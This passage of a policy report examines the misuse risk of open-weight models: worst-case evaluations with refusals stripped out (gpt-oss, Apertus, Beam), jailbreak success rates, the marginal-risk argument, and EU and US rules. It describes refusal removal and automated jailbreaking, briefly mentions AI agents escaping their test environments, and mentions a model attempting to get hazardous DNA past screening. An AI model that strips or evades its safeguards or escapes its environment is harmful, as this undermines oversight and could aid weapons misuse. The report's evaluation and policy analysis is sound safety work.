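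For biology, "High" means that a model gives novices enough help to create a known biological threat. The imagined attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, and could collect specialist data, but couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Wallace and colleagues took the role of this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. They made one version that almost never refused, and trained another to be as capable as possible in biology when using a web browser. They published only an outline of the process and did not release the altered weights.

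OpenAI ran four biology evaluations of its own, covering long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, practical knowledge that rarely appears in papers, and two kinds of troubleshooting. For one of the troubleshooting tests, which was new, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, then introduced errors for the model to diagnose. SecureBio, the organisation behind BioTIER, helped run four more tests.

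Refusals are the wrong thing to measure because they can hide what a model is able to do. The released model scored zero on the long written questions because it declined to answer them. After the additional training, it scored higher than the human experts, whose baseline was about 20%.

The altered model did worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and stayed below the expert baseline even after training aimed at that weakness. Taking the model's most common answer from many attempts at the same question didn't help either.

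Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and from the browsing tool. Wallace and colleagues mention this only in passing, while explaining why their cyberattack training achieved so little. An attacker with a much smaller budget might therefore come close to OpenAI's worst case, and a developer that can't afford the full procedure can still learn a lot by testing its model with the refusals removed and a search tool added.

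Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3, then one of its leading closed models, to be below "High". The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on OpenAI's test of practical knowledge and lower on its other three tests. On SecureBio's tests, the two models scored about the same on average.

The open models in the comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four, though mostly by a small margin. It matched Kimi K2 on practical knowledge, was slightly ahead of DeepSeek on one troubleshooting test and was clearly ahead of all three only on the new one. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek with browsing.

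This comparison was unfair to gpt-oss because the researchers didn't give the other open models the same additional training. Comparing the worst case for their own model with the ordinary performance of the others made the release look like a bigger advance than it was. They also compared the released gpt-oss, without browsing, with the other models. On most of those tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well or better.

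OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached "High" even with this training. Wallace and colleagues write that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and that their results contributed to the decision to release the model. Outside groups, including SecureBio and the evaluation nonprofit METR, gave feedback, but OpenAI made the final judgement about its own product.

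The group reached a single verdict on biological and chemical risk, but all eight of these evaluations concern biology. They provide little direct evidence about chemical weapons and none about explosives, which the study does not cover. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data was limited, that most of their tests used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones, and that a more determined attacker might restore some of the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

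### What has changed since 2025

gpt-oss was found to add little beyond what the open models available in August 2025 already offered. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have since replaced their models in that comparison, so a developer today can't establish that a new model is safe to release by showing that it is no better than Kimi K2 or that it is worse than o3. A score below o3's would be reassuring, but few leading open models of late 2026 are likely to score that low.

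The most capable closed models had already advanced by the time OpenAI published the study. In July 2025, the company began treating ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks with tools, as "High" in biology. If open models lag closed ones by four months to a year, an open model with equivalent capability arrived between November 2025 and July 2026. This estimate is rough, because open models may lag further behind in practical biology than they do in general, and a company can treat a model as "High" without proof that it has reached that level.

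Written tests have also become less useful for ruling out danger. Wallace and colleagues could cite a troubleshooting task on which gpt-oss fell short of experts. But when Reflection AI tested 13 open models in November 2026, every model beat the human reference scores in molecular biology and in laboratory work with human pathogens. One of them was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had placed below "High", so beating experts on written tests doesn't show that a model is dangerous. However, a developer whose model beats experts can no longer use the result as evidence of safety, and needs evidence of what people can do with the model, which is slower and more expensive to collect.

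The worst case for gpt-oss itself may also have worsened, even though its weights haven't changed. Attackers can now use better training methods, larger datasets and better search tools than OpenAI had in 2025. A worst-case assessment has to allow for this, because the developer can't withdraw the model when the estimate goes out of date.

### Apertus 1.5 and the stripped versions

Apertus is a Swiss family of open models led by two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the supercomputing centre CSCS. Version 1.5, released in October 2026, comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the developers argue, much as OpenAI did, that testers have to judge a model's usefulness for dangerous purposes without its refusals, since anyone can remove them after release.

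They therefore made a stripped version of each release candidate and tested it by hand. A single risk that was both likely and serious would have stopped the release. The testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and assumed a moderately sophisticated attacker trying to make an indiscriminate weapon at home.

The stripped models produced realistic-looking recipes for CBRNE weapons. Xu and colleagues judged that none of the recipes they examined contained enough information to assemble a weapon at home from the recipe alone, and that none went beyond what was available on the web. The models refused less often in Serbian. This would have been a serious finding in an assessment based on refusals, but it did not change the verdict here because the developers had already assumed that the refusals would be gone.

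Xu and colleagues describe the model family's limited capability as its main defence against malicious use. On a general set of harmful requests, the smaller model complied with 1.3% of direct requests but 31.5% of those that people had written to get around its safeguards.

The standard of "enough for home assembly alone" is lenient, because an attacker can combine an incomplete recipe with other sources. The comparison with the web partly addresses this, but it looks for new information and could miss the value of a clear explanation. Outsiders also can't tell how many recipes the team examined. The team withholds its detailed criteria because they could help an attacker, but offers its review on request. It also took the sensible precaution of giving the stripped versions to outside evaluators to assess their CBRNE capabilities, including Spiez Laboratory, part of the Swiss civil protection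 office.

Xu and colleagues left biological weapons out of their threat model because making them requires specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons because the parts are hard to obtain and assemble. The equipment argument is weak by itself. An attacker's access to a laboratory doesn't depend on which model they use, so every developer could use the same reasoning to skip tests for biological weapons risks. The team accepts that such tests are important for the most capable models, and argues more convincingly that a medium-sized model isn't one of them.

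Their benchmark results support that argument. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that includes biology, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 scored 56.7%, compared with 54.9% for its predecessor and 57.1% for Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B. An attacker would apparently gain little biological knowledge by switching to Apertus. The exclusion would be much harder to defend for a larger model.

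The assessment is also less demanding than OpenAI's, because the team describes stripping the models but not training them further on weapons. OpenAI's experience suggests that skipping this training may not leave much risk undetected. However, Apertus comes with its training data, code and intermediate versions, which give anyone who wants to train it further an unusually good start.

### Beam, with Kimi K3 as the yardstick

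Reflection AI judged Beam mainly by the marginal standard. Its framework rates a model "Limited" when the release neither materially shifts the balance between attackers and defenders nor materially expands the threats, relative to comparable open-weight models. Beam got this rating for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Its most important comparison was with Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026. The table shows both models' scores on four tests, along with the highest score among the 13 open models that Reflection AI tested.

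| Test | Beam | Kimi K3 | Highest of 13 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 33% |
| Virology laboratory methods | 52.0% | 50.5% | 56.4% | 21.1% |
| Advanced biology problems | 37.9% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 14% |
| Knowledge related to chemical weapons | 62.4% | 77.0% | 78.2% | Not given |

Kimi K3 scored considerably higher than Beam on three of the tests and slightly lower on virology. Beam ranked in the middle of the models compared in molecular biology and advanced problems, and near the bottom in chemistry, where scores ran from 58.6% to 78.2%. This is good evidence that Beam didn't advance what open-weight models can do in general biology or chemistry. The evidence is less clear for practical work with human pathogens, because Beam had the highest virology score by a fraction of a point.

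Reflection AI also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. It gave Beam to ten of them and Kimi K3 to the other ten. Each participant had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a pandemic virus, using only the assigned model. An expert graded the plans, and nobody carried them out.

The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference isn't statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices.

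A trial of 20 people is much too small to support that conclusion. One score above zero in a group of ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The trial also had no group working without a model, so it could compare Beam with Kimi K3 but couldn't measure the uplift from either. The one high score deserves more attention than it gets in an average. It may have been due to luck or unusual ability, but an attacker is also likely to be an unusual person, and the best result in a group is more dangerous to the public than the typical one.

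A more basic weakness is that the safety chapter of Beam's technical report describes no tests of a version with its refusals removed or one trained further on weapons. Reflection AI also doesn't mention removing the refusals for the planning trial, so the low scores could be partly due to refusals. The multiple-choice tests largely avoid this problem because their questions are less likely to trigger refusals.

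Reflection AI paid Gray Swan, the startup behind the Frontier Hazard Tracker, to attack the released model, Beam. Gray Swan used an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts at each of 50 biological scenarios and 50 chemical ones, the latter including explosives. It succeeded at least once in fewer than half of the scenarios in each group. This result and Beam's fairly high refusal scores on BioTIER help show how well its refusals hold up, but neither would apply to a copy with the refusals removed, and Beam's licence lets anyone alter the model. Such a copy would probably keep most of what Beam had learned about pathogens and toxic chemicals, because the pretraining filters that Reflection AI describes mainly removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content. The company says it will add filters aimed at individual harms in future training.

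Using Kimi K3 as the baseline also has a drawback, because the comparison can show that Beam is no more dangerous than Kimi K3 but not that Kimi K3 was safe to release. Showing that would require testing Kimi K3 in its worst case against a fixed threshold, which Reflection AI's tests don't do.

### When small steps add up

The marginal argument is attractive because it is based on what a decision will change. If an attacker can already download a model as capable as the new one, withholding the new one barely inconveniences the attacker, while researchers, hospitals and companies lose a tool they could have used. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier releases, partly because a company can do little about an open model after releasing it. BioTIER gives the argument some support, since DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly all the dangerous prompts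 that at least one model in the study answered.

The difficulty is that each release becomes part of the comparison for the next. Let R₀ be what an attacker can do with the best open model today, and Rₙ what an attacker can do after n more releases. The marginal steps add up to the whole distance:

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

Suppose the danger threshold is 20 points above the best open model, and each developer releases only models that are at most two points better than anything already available. The tenth release can reach the threshold, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds very little.

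Steps of that size would be hard to detect. Reflection AI's virology test has 107 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the margin, but probably not enough to distinguish a two-point improvement from none. A finding of "no material difference" can therefore mean that the test had too few questions to detect one.

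Developers have already begun to justify releasing open-weight models by comparing them with models that were themselves justified this way. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by comparing it with Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1. Fifteen months later, Reflection AI justified releasing Beam by comparing it with 12 models, including gpt-oss, and another developer will presumably use Beam in the same way. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could push the frontier to high or critical levels without any single large jump, and they asked developers to consider absolute risk as well.

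The baseline can also jump all at once. If one developer publishes a much more capable model without any assessment, every other developer can use it as the new baseline the next day, so the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. Reflection AI's "Limited" rating is vulnerable to this problem because its definition refers to comparable open-weight models. If all of those models had exceeded the danger threshold, a new model that exceeded it by the same amount could still be rated "Limited".

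Defenders of the marginal argument can reply that an absolute limit doesn't help much at that point. Withholding a model that exceeds the limit leaves the others in circulation, and attackers will use those. This reply is strong when an equally capable model is available, but developers can easily make it when the available models are less capable.

Two models with the same test score may not be equally useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues note that their scores might miss differences in how easy a model is to run, how easy it is to train further, and how often it makes factual errors. Reflection AI advertises that Beam needs only a third to a quarter of the computing power of many models in its class. This benefits customers, but it also lets more people run a capable model without going through a hosting company. A fair comparison would alter both models in the same way before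 testing them, and would consider what they cost to run as well as their scores.

The argument that a release adds little risk because an equal model is already available is much weaker when that model is only expected. Even if a developer is confident that a competitor will publish a similar model in four months, waiting until then gives governments and laboratories time to prepare. If several developers all expect one another to publish, each can use the others' plans to justify its own release, and one of them will publish first even though no equal model was available.

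A developer can keep the useful part of the marginal argument by using a fixed baseline. For several years, it could compare every new model with the open models available on a set date, or with what people can do using the internet and no model. Each comparison would then show the total increase in capability since the baseline. The developer could still release a model above the danger threshold because an equally capable one was already available, but it would have to say so openly instead of reporting that the risk was limited.

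## What should be required of those who publish or host model weights?

A developer that tests its model thoroughly before release competes with others that don't, and the least careful developer can set the baseline for the rest. Only a rule binding all developers would change this. By December 2026, the European Union had binding rules for the most capable open-weight models on its market. The US government relied on voluntary agreements and had reportedly left open-weight models out of its testing programme.

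### What the EU AI Act asks of open releases

The EU AI Act places duties on providers, the organisations that develop a general-purpose model and put it on the European market. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), they must prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model has "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm, its provider must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks.

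Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary. Open Future's *European Commission clarifies conditions for benefiting from exceptions* locates the exemptions in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the Act. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must also let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* notes that a licence that omits even one of these rights doesn't count. Meta's Llama models have restrictive licence terms, so they would probably not qualify even though anyone can download them.

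Models with systemic risk lose all the exemptions. This is sensible, because publishing a model can replace some paperwork but doesn't make a dangerous model harder to misuse. A downstream company can learn a lot about an open model by examining it, so it needs fewer documents from the developer.

The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 7 × 10²³ operations, or 7% of the threshold. A model of that size runs on an ordinary computer and would not normally be subject to the testing duties. A threshold based on training compute suits dangers that grow with a model's general ability, such as help with pandemic viruses. It suits explosives less well, because a small model may be capable enough to help.

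### Who answers for a stripped copy

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the thresholds as a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. Anyone who crosses the higher threshold takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

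Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation than these figures. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with unusually long training runs of 305 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the original training. That is about 0.06% of the original computation, and an attacker would have to train for 600 times as long to reach a third. Removing refusals usually takes even less computation, by a wide margin. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expected few current modifications to qualify when it issued its guidelines.

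The high threshold protects hospitals, start-ups and researchers who adapt models for ordinary purposes, few of whom could meet a large developer's obligations. But it also means that someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the copy doesn't become a provider. The Act's main protection is then the original developer's duty to assess systemic risk, and that assessment is of little use unless it covers what the model can do without its refusals.

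### What the Commission has enforced

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (AWP, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

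The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

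On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that investigations could follow and admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). These questions concern closed models, whose developers can search their own records. Developers of open-weight models have no such records for copies that other people run. They can monitor those copies only indirectly, for example by looking for versions stripped of their safeguards and for reports of misuse.

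Models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 (2024), have extra time to comply. The Commission could restrict such a model's distribution in Europe, but copies people have already downloaded would keep working.

### American rules and voluntary testing

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which asks federal agencies to design a voluntary testing framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance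 for publishing AI models.

A model with exceptional knowledge of virology or toxic chemicals but ordinary hacking skills would not meet this definition. The timetable also assumes that a developer will share the model with selected partners first, but publishing the weights gives everyone the model at once.

Officials told AI companies on 4 August that the White House framework for testing AI models would not apply to open-weight models, according to people familiar with the meeting (The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. The White House finalised the framework that month but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders couldn't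 check how it defined an open model or whether it made exceptions.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued that regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. AI does change too quickly for detailed technical rules to be a good idea. But a requirement to test a model with its refusals removed should stay useful for longer, because it doesn't depend on any particular technique for removing them.

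Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft as companies that had been submitting models to the Commerce Department's testing centre before the order. On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six companies, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, all of which publish some weights. The accord calls for companies to monitor their models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also calls for an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor could examine an open-weight model before release, but companies could not do most of the deployment monitoring on downloaded copies.

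States have gone further than the federal government. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that New York and California have passed a series of laws on frontier models. State AI laws seem to cover subjects such as risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists laws on these subjects among those that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic would override. Disclosure and evaluation work as well for open releases as for closed ones, but incident reporting works less well because the developer may never hear of the incident.

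The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that many of the leading open-weight models come from China, where developers are subject to Beijing's laws and content rules. Content rules don't guarantee that a model will refuse weapons requests. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, had the lowest refusal rate of the 52 models in BioTIER.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

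In the summer of 2026 some US officials considered restricting open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face were among its first supporters, and Google and OpenAI joined later.

The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without paying to train their own. They expect this to increase competition and free customers from depending on a single supplier. They admit that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that openness lets many researchers find and fix weaknesses.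 They add that closed models can be breached or misused too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

This argument comes from cybersecurity, and the letter doesn't discuss chemical, biological or explosive weapons. When a defender finds a flaw in a program, the fix can reach every user within days. No similar fix can protect a railway station from a home-made bomb, so giving the police the same model as the bomber doesn't offset the bomber's advantage. The letter also calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is risky because nobody can withdraw released weights after the harm occurs.

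Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on the company's website. In it, Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

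He rejects the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology. He worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deploy even in the best case. He wants mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model is released, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

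Amodei's argument about biology is a prediction, and the trial by Hong and colleagues didn't establish that mid-2025 models help novices much in the laboratory. But he proposes testing each model, so nobody has to take the prediction on trust. The signatories have no comparable way to find out whether they are wrong before the weights are public.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because it sells closed models that compete with free ones. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and says this was never his aim. Mandatory testing could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. A closed model might pass because of the filters around it, while an open model with the same knowledge would fail, and testers would be right to treat them differently. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic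 rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems and hand leadership in open models to other countries. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* adds that restrictions won't stop sophisticated actors but will affect people who need open models to analyse sensitive data or carry out authorised security tests. It recommends regulating capability and risk rather than openness alone, which is close to what Amodei proposes.

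Almost no one in this debate publicly defends a complete ban on open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* observes that nobody has admitted to leading the side against them. The current disagreement is about whether the most capable models should have to pass a test before publication, and who would run it.

### Tech Against Terrorism's proposals and Hugging Face's answer

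Tech Against Terrorism also opposes a ban on open models, and says intervention should focus on how models are evaluated and distributed. In July it asked developers to test for terrorist misuse as a separate category before release, to check whether models answer differently when the user states a different purpose, and to extend refusal training beyond the most recognisable threats. It complained that government reviews concentrate on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and treat terrorism as secondary. It asked governments to track the circulation of stripped models as a major national-security concern.

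Its October proposals went further. According to CBS News, the organisation wants governments and developers to pay for independent benchmarks, developers to release models whose safeguards are harder to remove, and public repositories to prohibit models whose safeguards have been removed.

Independent benchmarks are the easiest of these to justify, since they are cheap and restrict nobody. Tech Against Terrorism runs such a benchmark and would presumably benefit from the funding, so it would be better to pay for several competing tests. It is too early to require that models resist having their refusals removed, because no published method reliably achieves this. A law requiring it now would either stop open releases or lead developers to make claims that outside testers would soon disprove. It would be reasonable to require developers to report how long their models' refusals lasted under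 a standard attack.

Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that some of the recommendations are "incompatible with open research" and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. He also said they fall outside the solutions that academics, open-source developers and other groups usually propose. It is unclear from the published statement which recommendations he meant, but the proposed ban on stripped models would affect Hugging Face most directly. The company says it already moderates uploads and acts against models that violate its content policy.

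Jernite's evidence that refusals can block useful work is that closed models hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in. This supports the case for open-weight models more than the case for stripping out their refusals. Hugging Face used a copy of GLM 5.2 that the published accounts don't describe as stripped, so an ordinary open-weight model was apparently permissive enough.

### Controls on chips and training data

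Governments could intervene before an open-weight model exists. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China and to act against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. He argues that Chinese developers can't build models more powerful than American ones without American chips, and that having fewer powerful models beyond the reach of US law would indirectly reduce the risk of cyber and biological attacks.

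Chip controls are a blunt way to prevent weapons misuse. They could delay the most capable Chinese releases, but legitimate users would have to wait for those models too, and the controls don't affect small models or those already published. They are also hard to enforce. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of illegally acquiring Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to The Straits Times, and Moonshot went on to publish the weights of Kimi K3. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule in November to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only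 if they target the right chokepoints.

Filtering hazardous text out of the training data is more precise. A regulator could require developers of capable models to filter out the most dangerous virology and to disclose which subjects they removed. Judging by the experiments with biology, this would affect most users little, though some biologists would lose a helpful assistant. Scientists with a good reason could use a closed model whose provider verifies their identity.

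A rule requiring developers to filter training data would fail if a developer outside its reach published an unfiltered model of similar ability. It would also do nothing about existing models and little to stop new ones from helping with explosives. The training-data summaries that the EU requires could help outsiders check compliance if they were detailed enough, but more than 30 companies had not published adequate summaries when the AI Office wrote to them in August.

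### Tests before release

An organisation controls every copy of its model only until it publishes the weights. A mandatory test before then, with the model's refusals removed, could stop the release of a model that gives substantial help with a biological or chemical weapon. It could also give governments some warning of what people will soon be able to download.

Good tests are expensive, which burdens small developers most. This is a reason to exempt models that are clearly weaker than those already available, as Amodei suggests for universities and start-ups. Researchers and companies waiting to use a model would also lose a month or two, but that is a short time compared with the years the weights may stay in circulation.

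A testing requirement binds only developers in the countries that impose it. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that in August 2026, 60% of the traffic from American users on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. He notes that this leaves out people who run the models on their own machines. If the United States tested only American models, many Americans would go on using untested ones, and attackers could too.

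Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because AI-assisted biological weapons threaten it too. This is plausible for pandemics, which cross borders, but less convincing for improvised explosives and firearms, because governments may see these as mainly local problems and disagree about what a model should refuse.

National testing still has some value without a global agreement. If a domestic model is well ahead of other open models, delaying its release keeps the added capability from people who would misuse it, at least until other models catch up. If the model is behind, testing will usually show that its release would change little, and the government should then allow it.

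### Staged and conditional release

A developer can release a model in stages instead of keeping it closed forever or publishing the weights on the first day. It can offer the model through its own service, give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them later if nothing alarming happens. The developer can correct mistakes while it hosts the model, and the delay gives society time to prepare.

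The time gained depends on competitors. If a developer delays publication by d months, and somebody else will publish an equally capable and permissive model in t months, the protection lasts for:

months gained = the smaller of d and t

If a developer delays releasing a model's weights for 12 months and a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model after four, the delay protects the public for only four months, but legitimate users of the delayed model still wait 12. A developer could therefore review the delay whenever a comparable model appears instead of fixing its length in advance.

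A lack of misuse during the hosted stage can also mislead developers about how safe it is to release the weights. Users of the hosted model face refusals, filters and the risk of losing their accounts, but attackers who have the weights can remove these safeguards. Developers need to run worst-case tests during the hosted stage as well as monitor their customers.

The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American AI companies an exemption they want from antitrust law, so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, the companies would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models passed independent risk evaluations. The institute hopes this would draw users away from Chinese models, which it says are far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones.

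This trade gives companies a reason to accept independent evaluation without a general mandate. But a company that must publish every year to keep a valuable legal exemption has an incentive to find an evaluator who will approve the model. The scheme would need to limit companies' choice of evaluator and let them miss a scheduled release without penalty when a model fails. It also wouldn't bind companies that have no use for the exemption, including foreign ones.

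### Duties of repositories

A repository can remove models stripped of their safeguards, hide them from search results or check who downloads them. This would mostly stop people who lack the patience or skill to look elsewhere, but they include some attackers. A platform that serves millions of people shouldn't make the most dangerous files the easiest to download.

A complete ban would affect people who study attacks on AI models and people who use permissive models for fiction, medicine or security work. It would also cover thousands of small models that contain too little knowledge to help much with a weapon. A rule aimed at stripped copies of the most capable models would affect fewer legitimate users and still cover most of the danger from pathogens and toxins. The repository could keep such copies available to identified researchers, much as SecureBio reserves its most hazardous material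 for people who test safeguards.

Enforcing even a narrow rule requires the host to recognise a stripped model. Searching for words such as "uncensored" works only until uploaders change the label, and the alternative is to test the files. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism said its benchmark cost $500, but did not make clear whether that covered one model or all 162 in the October run. Testing the 29,000 repositories the organisation counted would cost roughly $90,000 if $500 covers the whole run, and $14.5 million if it covers one model. Many of those repositories hold duplicates, so the actual cost should be lower, and a short screening test on only the most capable models would cost even less.

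Removed files can reappear on smaller sites, on file-sharing networks or on platforms in countries without the rule. People can also strip the original themselves, and the repository can't prevent this while it hosts the unaltered weights. A ban therefore adds some delay and inconvenience. It would also push stripped models onto obscure sites, where researchers would find them harder to count and examine, which may be part of what Jernite means by harm to the wider ecosystem.

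### Duties of hosting companies

Companies that run open-weight models for customers have more control than repositories, because every request passes through their machines. They could filter CBRNE requests to each model, refuse to serve copies with their safeguards removed to unidentified customers, and keep records of blocked attempts. Filters can be selective. In July 2026, Google's interface blocked most of BioTIER's dangerous prompts but few of the harmless ones.

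Duties on hosts would have the greatest effect on the largest models, which few people can run at home. The Manhattan Institute lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that host Chinese open models, and says competition between them pushes prices towards the cost of computing. At those prices, a host that pays for filters and customer checks may lose business to one that doesn't. A legal minimum for all hosts would remove that disadvantage. It would also apply to anyone who sells access to a model stripped of its safeguards, like the maker of the extremist chatbot in Tech Against Terrorism's October report.

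Screening requests would reduce privacy and hinder legitimate work. Banks, hospitals and law firms often choose open models because they don't want an outside company to read their requests. A host could run automatic filters without keeping ordinary conversations, but then it couldn't link a series of suspicious requests to one customer. Biologists would meet more refusals unless the host verified them and relaxed the filter for them, which takes staff and money.

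A customer can get around duties on hosts by using a host in another country or by renting a server and installing the model there. Someone running a small model needs no host. These duties would therefore do more to limit requests that need a very capable model than requests about explosives or firearms, for which a model that runs on a laptop may be enough.

### Controls on materials and laboratory supply

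An attacker with perfect instructions still needs materials. Sellers of explosive ingredients can check their customers and report suspicious orders, and companies that make DNA can screen the sequences people order. These controls work the same way whether the buyer learned what to order from an open model with its safeguards removed, a closed model or a book. They are the only measures discussed here that don't weaken when someone in another country publishes a model.

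Controls on materials also have drawbacks. Farmers, miners, teachers and laboratories buy many of the substances that can be used in weapons, and every additional check delays some of these buyers. The controls are weakest for materials with many everyday uses, since a seller can't treat each ordinary purchase as suspicious. To cover home-made firearms, states would have to extend their rules from finished weapons to parts and equipment.

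Buyers can get around these controls by using foreign suppliers with weaker checks, and AI models may provide another way. Beam attempted all ten of Reflection AI's tasks on getting hazardous DNA past screening, though it did them poorly. Suppliers will need to test their own screening against capable models that don't refuse. Amodei fears that a model could help people make pandemic viruses from widely available materials. If he is right, supply controls would miss the worst case. Even so, they are probably the most useful safeguard for explosives and most chemicals, where filtering and release tests help least.

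### What Congress had proposed by December 2026

Most of the American bills focus on the moment of release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the first of the year's main House drafts in June. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft, joined other members in introducing the FRONTIER Act in July. The table compares it with three later proposals.

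| Proposal | Who must comply | Harms it names | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
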